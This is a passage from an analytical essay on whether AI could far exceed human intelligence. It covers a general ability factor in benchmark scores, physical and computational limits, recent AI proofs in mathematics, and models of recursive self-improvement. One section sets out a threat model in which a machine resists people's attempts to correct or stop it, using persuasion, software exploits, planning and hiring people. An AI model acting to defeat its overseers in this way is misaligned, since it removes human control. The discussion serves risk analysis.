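### Whether abilities rise together

Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker that October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He says his argument needs no more than this. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6 requires no theory of intelligence, since the later model is better at practically everything. The comparison with people is different, because a machine can pass people at one task decades before it passes them at another.

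Alexander argues that abilities tend to rise together. He says that psychologists have found a common factor like *g* in rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found one across primates, and that MacLean and colleagues extended a similar finding to birds. He thinks these studies confirm the common-sense belief that chimpanzees are smarter than mice, and that the common factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel read the animal research differently, stressing that many species are very good at the few things their way of life demands and poor at much else.

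Animals can differ in general ability and still have specialized skills. Chimpanzees may beat mice on most tests, while bats beat chimpanzees at finding their way in the dark. A common factor in animals would be weak evidence about machines, because animals share an evolutionary history and have brains made of neurons. Evidence from AI systems is more relevant. Alexander says that the models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills.

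Researchers can check this with the statistics that psychologists use for *g*. They collect the scores of many models on many tests and ask how much of the variation a single number per model could account for. The answer depends on how strongly the tests correlate, meaning how far models that do well on one also do well on another. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, and there are *K* tests, the best single number accounts for this share of the variation:

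share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If five tests are uncorrelated (r = 0), the share is 20 percent, or one test's worth. It rises to 100 percent if the models' scores on all five are perfectly correlated (r = 1). A high share therefore means less when there are only a few tests.

A general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human mental test scores, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The share is higher for AI models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found about 66 percent across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 percent across 156 models and 10 tests, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79 percent among recent leading models.

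Scores correlate even across different kinds of tests. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds, compared with 0.79 between tests of the same kind. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also describes a second dimension beyond the common factor. It is named after Anthropic's Claude models, which at the time tended to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

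So Alexander is right that AI abilities have tended to rise together, but this is partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. As Epoch AI warns, a sample that spans several years will therefore show high correlations even between abilities that have little to do with each other. Krakauer tried to remove this effect in a sample of 19 models and five tests, where one number accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. He subtracted the part of each score that he could predict from the model's release date. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71, and the share of variation that one number accounted for fell to 77 percent, which matches the formula, so release dates explain only part of the common factor.

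It may be weakening. When Krakauer compared models only with others from the same period, on four tests, the share fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 80 percent in mid-2024 and 64 percent after that. He suggests that models are starting to specialise. But the last figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend, and the 79 percent share among recent leading models is evidence against a decline.

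The choice of tests also affects the result. An analysis of 29 models by Burnell and others in 2023 found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these factors were correlated, at 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such conflicts arise partly because the tests cover too narrow a range of abilities. Most of them consist of written problems of the kind that developers train models to solve, and different models learn from much the same text. If researchers added tests of catching a ball or noticing that a friend is upset, the common factor might explain less of the variation in scores.

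These studies also compare models only with each other, not with people, and better tests would not remove that limit. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 at proving theorems and 10, 15 and 20 at making sense of a cluttered room. A single number can rank the models because any model that is better at one task is also better at the other. A person who scores 30 and 95 has no place in that ranking, because they beat all three models at making sense of the room but lose to two of them at proving theorems. Machines' scores can therefore share a strong common factor even if the machines are "strange" compared with us.

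### A hypothetical model with uneven abilities

A single total score is of little use for a system with wide gaps in its abilities. Suppose a model supplies the main ideas for a faster way to find the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns, after specialists had looked for such a method for decades without success.

This imagined model can contribute ideas that specialists had missed for decades. But when it does not know a fact, it guesses more often than it says "I don't know", which most children can do.

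How much the guessing matters depends on what the model is used for. It does little harm in mathematics, where a wrong idea will fail when someone tries to prove it, but it could seriously harm a patient if the question is about the dose of a medicine. There is no sensible way to average the two results into a level of intelligence, though someone who knows the task can say which result matters.

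### What a conflict would require

The concern about machines that exceed human abilities does not depend on ranking intelligence on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that any weighting of all abilities would be arbitrary, but the concern is about a conflict in which people try to correct or stop a machine and fail. The abilities that count are those that would help the machine in that conflict. They probably include finding flaws in software, persuading people, planning several moves ahead and inventing new technology, but not folding laundry.

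One species can endanger another that outperforms it at some tasks. Dolphins are far better than people at finding objects by echolocation, but they still drown in people's fishing nets. People endanger dolphins whether or not they rank higher on a scale of intelligence that covers every possible task. Similarly, a machine that could plan and persuade better than anyone would be dangerous even if it made obvious mistakes about pictures of hands.

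Unevenness could still protect people if the machine lacks an ability it needs. If a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the machine gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole plan works only about 36 percent of the time. A machine that often guesses when it should check would do worse. People cannot count on this, because a machine may be able to work around its weaknesses. It could use other software to check its answers, hire people to do what it does badly, or choose a plan that avoids the weak spot. People may also be able to deny a machine the power to use the abilities it has.

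Without a single scale, the first step of the argument has to be that machines can exceed people at enough of the abilities that would decide a conflict. Each of these abilities needs its own evidence, because skill at mathematics does not prove skill at persuasion. The common factor among AI models makes it more likely that a model that improves at one will improve at the other, but it does not show that the model will surpass people at both.

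Doubts about ranking intelligence on one scale weaken forecasts more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless minds can at least be put in order from less to more intelligent. Exponential growth also needs a scale with meaningful units. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure, so that progress seems to be accelerating. If we replace each score with the number of times it has doubled from 1, the same models score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and progress looks steady. Both sets of numbers put the models in the same order, and neither is wrong.

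Test scores do not show how much more capable one person or system is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a maths test on which one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, which does not make the first person 50 percent better at maths. Combined scores such as Epoch AI's have the same problem, because the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the underlying statistical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a single number to predict each AI model's test results, but acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities.

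A forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty by predicting something that has its own units, such as how long a job would take a skilled person, what it costs or how often the machine succeeds. Such forecasts are narrower, since they can cover when a machine may manage a month's programming work but not when it will be "twice as smart as a human". There will also be no single date on which machines overtake people, because they did so at chess in 1997 and have yet to do so at some household chores.

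### IQ scores and blunders

The critics' case is strongest against judging a machine by one kind of test. A high IQ score is evidence of a person's other abilities because psychologists have found that these abilities go together in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that this is a fact about one species. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without having the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person. Pinker wrote in 2022 that if superintelligence meant extremely high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

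The same reasoning counts against sceptics who dismiss a system because of one silly mistake. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program puts it in the wrong category. In experiments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This weakens the claim by critics that such failures prove the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions cause people to make mistakes that might look ridiculous to a creature that does not make them, but nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

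We can still learn from a blunder about the task on which it occurs, and a company that relies on an image-recognition program should want to know how to fool it. Blunders can also reveal how a system works. In his first exchange with Aaronson, Pinker defended collecting GPT-3's errors as evidence that the model does not process language as people do. The model's capability is a separate question, since a different method can also work, as it does when an aeroplane flies differently from a bird.

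Schneider warns that people who wait for AI to behave like a normal person before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard. Chatbots already exceed people in so many ways that developers would have to make them worse at some tasks to produce a convincing human equal. A system could therefore become dangerous while still making mistakes that no adult would make.

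## How far above human ability machines could go

A machine only slightly better than the best people at planning or breaking into computers might be manageable, since people could combine their efforts against it. A much larger gap would be harder to make up. Whether such a gap is possible depends on how close people already are to the limits of thought. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but there is no sign that they are close to the limit in most other kinds of thinking.

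### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, by his estimate, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, much as humans are better at thinking than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that thought faster would presumably still not understand algebra. Bostrom added that any of the three could eventually invent the other two.

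Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital systems have over brains, and they expect these advantages to grow with computing power. The most obvious is speed. Developers can run a program on faster chips or spread its work over more of them, and current models can already process several books in seconds.

Exact copying is the important property for a collective superintelligence. Training a human researcher takes decades, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A developer can copy a trained model along with everything in its memory, run the copies while there is work for them, and stop them without losing anything. Developers can also combine what the copies learn. Learning slightly changes the numbers that make up a model, so if identical copies learn from different tasks, developers can average the changes and apply the result to all of them. People have to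 condense what they have learned into speech or writing before they can share it.

The quality of a machine's thinking is harder to trace to its hardware. A larger working memory should help, since a system that can consider a whole field's literature at once may notice connections that no person could, but nobody knows how much better its ideas would be. Genewein and colleagues also report a contrary argument from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people have to form compact, general ideas because they take in and give out information very slowly, and that a machine without this limit might never form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up many human ideas anyway, but it is unclear whether that makes up for not having the limit.

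The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. After five years the cost would be 1,024 (4^5) times lower, so a budget that runs 1,000 copies of a model today would run 1,024,000 copies of the same model. After ten years, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. These projections depend on the trend continuing, and companies may spend the savings on larger models rather than more copies.

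A million copies need not add up to one deeper thinker. Suppose a single attempt by a model has a probability *p* of hitting on the idea that a proof needs. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding an idea, a thousand copies have a 0.1 percent chance of success and a million copies have a 63 percent chance. But if the idea is one the model cannot come up with, the chance is zero and no number of copies will help. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places, so their attempts are not fully independent. And a person or program has to recognise the one good answer among a million.

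Human organisations gain from specialisation as well as from numbers, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far groups of near-identical models can do the same. They still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast, human-level copies would amount to a superintelligence, even if none were brilliant. This is plausible for work that splits easily into parts, such as searching a large program for flaws, but less so for a problem that depends on one idea nobody has had.

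Alexander Lerchner suspects that models trained on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not have reached general relativity, because it would have lacked calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If he is right, single models may stop improving near the human level until they can form new concepts from raw observation. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because no single person got from pre-Newtonian physics to general relativity either. It took many people more than two centuries, and they had telescopes and laboratories.

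### Limits on any mind

Physics limits how much computing anyone can do with a given amount of space, time and energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a machine that uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The brain has very roughly 10^14 connections between neurons, and if each carried 100 signals a second, the total would be 10^16 signals a second. Even if a computer needed 1,000 erasures to reproduce each signal, this limit would allow about 700 times the brain's activity on the same power, and a large data centre draws millions of times more power. Today's chips are nowhere near this efficient because of the limits of current engineering.

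The speed of light is more restrictive for very fast minds. A signal needs at least 67 thousandths of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, this is like waiting more than 18 hours for each message. Such a mind would have to be compact, or work like a group of people who write to each other.

Experiments also take time that faster thinking cannot remove, as Pinker pointed out. The same is true of construction. Finding out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years, unless someone can simulate the human body accurately enough to skip the trial. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate organisms, economies or the weather that accurately. A better thinker could still choose more informative experiments and run many of them at once. Slow testing would also limit how quickly a machine could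 turn its knowledge into influence.

No amount of intelligence can recover a fact that the available evidence leaves open. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrate this with an American election poll from May 2024. Of the people who answered, 54.4 percent supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of those approached had answered. Support in the whole population is:

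(share who answered × support among them) + (share who did not × support among those)

The poll doesn't measure Trump's support among people who didn't answer, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If 1.3 percent answered, they contribute 0.013 × 0.544 = 0.007 to his overall support, and everyone else contributes between 0 and 0.987. His support was therefore somewhere between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. Approaching ten times as many people would not narrow this range if the same share refused to answer.

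Only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow the range. For example, if the people who did not answer differ from those who did by at most five percentage points, Trump's support was between about 49 and 59 percent. But nobody can tell from the poll whether that assumption is true. Medical trials have a similar gap, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another.

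The same arithmetic would apply to a superintelligence, though it might be much better at thinking of other data to collect, such as a follow-up survey of people who had refused to answer. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current kinds of AI will beat people at choosing credible assumptions. This doubt is less convincing, because they mostly look at how published machine-learning methods fill in missing values, and a general-purpose model could read their work and apply it. They accept that AI may someday find a better approach that people cannot yet imagine.

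Imprecise measurements also limit prediction in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors grow quickly. If errors double every day, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner can lose a game that is stacked against it.

### Limits of computation

There are problems that no computer can solve. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements without a proof. Both limits would apply to a superintelligence. But they only rule out a single method that works in every case, and many individual cases are easy. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly stop. As far as anyone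 knows, people are subject to the same limits, so these results do not limit machines to human ability.

Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. Even a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, because that would mean searching a tree of moves too large for any computer. Chess programs still beat every human player, because good estimates can replace most of the search. Genewein and colleagues argue that this makes most theoretical limits a poor guide to practical ability. Ruling out a useful ability would require showing that no good approximation exists, and often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

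A presumed limit can also turn out to be wrong. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to determine whether any choice of true or false values meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

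In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation, for which a Claude model had found the core algorithm. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The exponent in the number of steps can therefore grow more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If, for illustration, it grew like the square root of *n*, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,000 for a method that takes 2^(n/10). But 2^100 steps is still far too many to run, so the refutation has not made hard problems easy.

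The refutation leaves open a more famous question, P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^3. A method that takes 2^√n steps eventually becomes slower than any fixed power, so it would not settle the question. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Anyone who says a superintelligence could not do something because the computation is too hard should therefore explain whether this rests on a theorem or a conjecture.

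AI has helped establish limits as well as remove them. Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can dramatically reduce how often they must consult the data only when a problem has special structure.

### Lower ceilings

A real machine might stop improving long before it reached any of these limits. Ord lists several ceilings that could stop it:

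- **Intelligence itself:** Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and some predictions would remain out of reach.
- **Resources:** Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Spreading further would be slow, and the volume within reach would grow only with the cube of the time spent travelling.
- **Hardware:** The best possible silicon chip may do far less computing with the same resources than physics allows.
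- **Algorithms:** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design with the same computing power.
- **Training data:** People never write down much of what they know, so a very intelligent system could still lack particular skills.
- **The starting system:** Some flaw in the first AI to improve itself could bring the process to an early halt.

These limits matter for predicting what a superintelligence would do, though new inventions could raise some of them. Ord warns against assuming that rapid self-improvement would continue until it produced a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. The improvement could stop at a much lower level, and projects that start from different designs might stop at different levels.

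He also thinks progress may level off where there is no clear way to rate an answer. Much recent training rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is right. This is possible for a proof or a piece of code, but no program can confirm whether a foreign policy is wise.

### Evidence from Go and mathematics

The board game Go showed early on that human skill can be far below the maximum, even after people have refined their play for more than two thousand years. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules alone. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used this information to look further ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the better moves the search found, which made the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion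 Lee Sedol. But Go suits this method unusually well, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and every game has a clear winner.

Computers can check mathematical proofs, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians. In September, OpenAI released a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof does not show that this can happen without an outside force. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

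On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

This matters for counting primes. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many there are up to a number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by more than this amount once *x* is at least 2,657:

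√x × ln(x) / 8π

For *x* = 1,000,000, the bound allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is wrong by about 130. The proof shows that the bound also holds for numbers too large to check by counting.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's standard statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. The certificate covers the original hypothesis. The code also proves a generalisation to a wider family of functions, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of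 the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

It is harder to say how much of the achievement is due to Claude. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes, in Quanta Magazine, contrasted these months of guided work with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, although none is as famous.

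*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks it is no longer reasonable to ask whether AI is solving only the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. He says the question was reasonable for earlier results, but no longer is because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

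The proof is beyond human scale. Written out, it took more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. It is unclear whether the proof is also deeper than human work. Torres reports that a number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which would fit Lerchner's view that models mainly recombine human concepts. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, refer to "the new ideas in this proof". Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years, and until then nobody can say how much of the result came from speed and memory and how much from better thinking.

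Outside mathematics, Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access gain greater control of a computer. They also mention AI agents that proposed new uses for existing drugs, though doctors still have to test these proposals on patients.

The strongest evidence therefore comes from fields where the limits matter least because answers are easy to check and experiments are quick or unnecessary. Machines have exceeded human ability in those fields, and no known law would stop them at the human level in any other. How far they could go elsewhere is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues say the known limits do not settle even whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Anyone who describes how such a machine might defeat people cannot assume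 that it would know everything or foresee every response, and needs to explain how it would get the information and time its plan requires.

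## How AI could speed up its own improvement

The second step of the argument is that machines may exceed people soon and by a wide margin. Whether they do depends largely on what happens when AI takes over the work of improving AI. Good expected an "intelligence explosion", but he did not work out how quickly it would happen or what might slow it down.

Rapid progress leaves less time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Laboratories and governments could correct for many such failures if AI took thirty years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but for very few if it took thirty weeks. Fast progress also widens the gap between competitors, as Ord points out. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its rival scores about 1.4 times as high. If progress becomes ten times faster, the same six months contain five doublings, and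 the leader scores 32 times as high.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into an argument whose premises people can accept or reject one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

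1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

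Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

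The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, and developers have kept extending it in both ways, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

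The third premise is Good's idea applied repeatedly, from each machine to its successor. For this to lead to AI++, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. But if a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the process can continue forever without intelligence reaching 22 percent above its starting level.

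Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thought the thesis plausible. He thought the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing of importance. He added that even if returns do diminish, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

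Chalmers also offered a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence has a single scale. It needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He called the strength of that link an open question. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motive. People might decide against building such systems, or the systems might see no advantage in creating successors. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

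### A model of the growth

An equation makes it easier to see when improvements accelerate and when they fade. Ord starts from one that economists often use for technological progress:

dA/dt = k × A^r

- A is a measure of the AI system's capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r determines how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress.

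In recent models of AI research, A usually stands for efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this doubles the pace of progress depends on two further numbers:

- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
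- β (beta), which is greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, a given amount of research produces a percentage improvement that is smaller by a factor of 2^β.

The two combine into a single exponent:

r = 1 + λ − β

If λ and β are equal, the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder problems. Then r is 1 and A grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up. For example, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.25, doubling A multiplies research output by about 1.68 and makes progress about 1.19 times harder. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of about 1.41, and r is 1.5.

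Small differences in r soon have large effects. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, A grows as follows:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. This is called hyperbolic growth, and its curve becomes vertical at a definite date. The units could be months or decades, depending on k.

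Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might describe progress well until the system approaches some ceiling on its ability. He also notes that a model in which A means efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers of the same quality. A real process could also improve their quality, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

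### The time each round takes

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of formula. If the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, capability eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date.

A more important problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when AI systems improve in steps. A person or program has to design the next system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the one after. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose a generation takes a year and adds A² to the system's capability, A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after five years. It remains finite in every year, whereas in the continuous version of the same rule it becomes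 infinite after one year.

AI capability can grow without limit before a fixed date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If that time stayed the same, only finitely many generations would fit before the date, and each would add a finite amount. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where it would shrink quickly enough. Suppose AI researchers run on chips that they keep making twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

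Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model stays the same.

Even a short minimum time per generation changes the outcome. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. If the times keep halving, capability becomes infinite after 24 months. If no generation can take less than 3 months, capability is 16 times its starting value after 24 months and then doubles every 3 months. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible: growth at the pace of human research, a period in which the growth rate rises, steady growth at machine pace, and finally a plateau.

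### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. He begins by arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often slows down. For example, world population rose so quickly in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

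Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but only because companies spent far more on research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not from whoever is working on them.

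His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays at the same speed, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. His fourth is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them creates heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Finally, he argues that performance rises much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

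Thorstad thinks Chalmers offers little to counter these reasons. The comparison with Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and a single example cannot show that a trend continues. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. This criticism is fair, because the proportionality thesis has to hold through dozens of generations, and Chalmers supports it with one example that predates all of them.

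Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence*. He held that the growth rate of intelligence equals the design effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. He supposed that systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that they become easier to improve as they become more capable. Once a system does its own design work, the effort also rises with its intelligence. The two effects multiply, so growth is proportional to the square of the system's intelligence. On Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

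Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, as the 18-fold fall in research productivity shows, and that faster hardware is not the same as greater intelligence. He accepts that some of Bostrom's other suggestions, such as better hardware and larger training datasets, are likely improvements, but he sees no reason to expect an intelligence explosion from them. He thinks others, such as a single programming insight that produces superintelligence, merely restate the hope for an explosion.

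### Replies to Thorstad

Diminishing returns do not rule out hyperbolic growth. In the table above, growth becomes vertical at r = 1.5 even though β is positive and every idea is harder to find than the last. A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, similarly argues that progress can accelerate as long as the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

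By Thorstad's own figure, for example, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. The number doubled 21 or 22 times in that period, so each doubling required only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Human researchers could supply that increase only with ever larger budgets. But in a case like Solomonoff's, each doubling in speed would double the research effort, far more than the extra 14 percent needed. So the fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites is compatible with an explosion, provided that machines do all the work and nothing else holds them up.

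That condition is hard to meet, which makes his points about bottlenecks and physical limits the more serious ones. Chip research also needs factories, energy and money, which do not double when the number of researchers doubles. Improving software needs no new factories, but it needs computing power for experiments.

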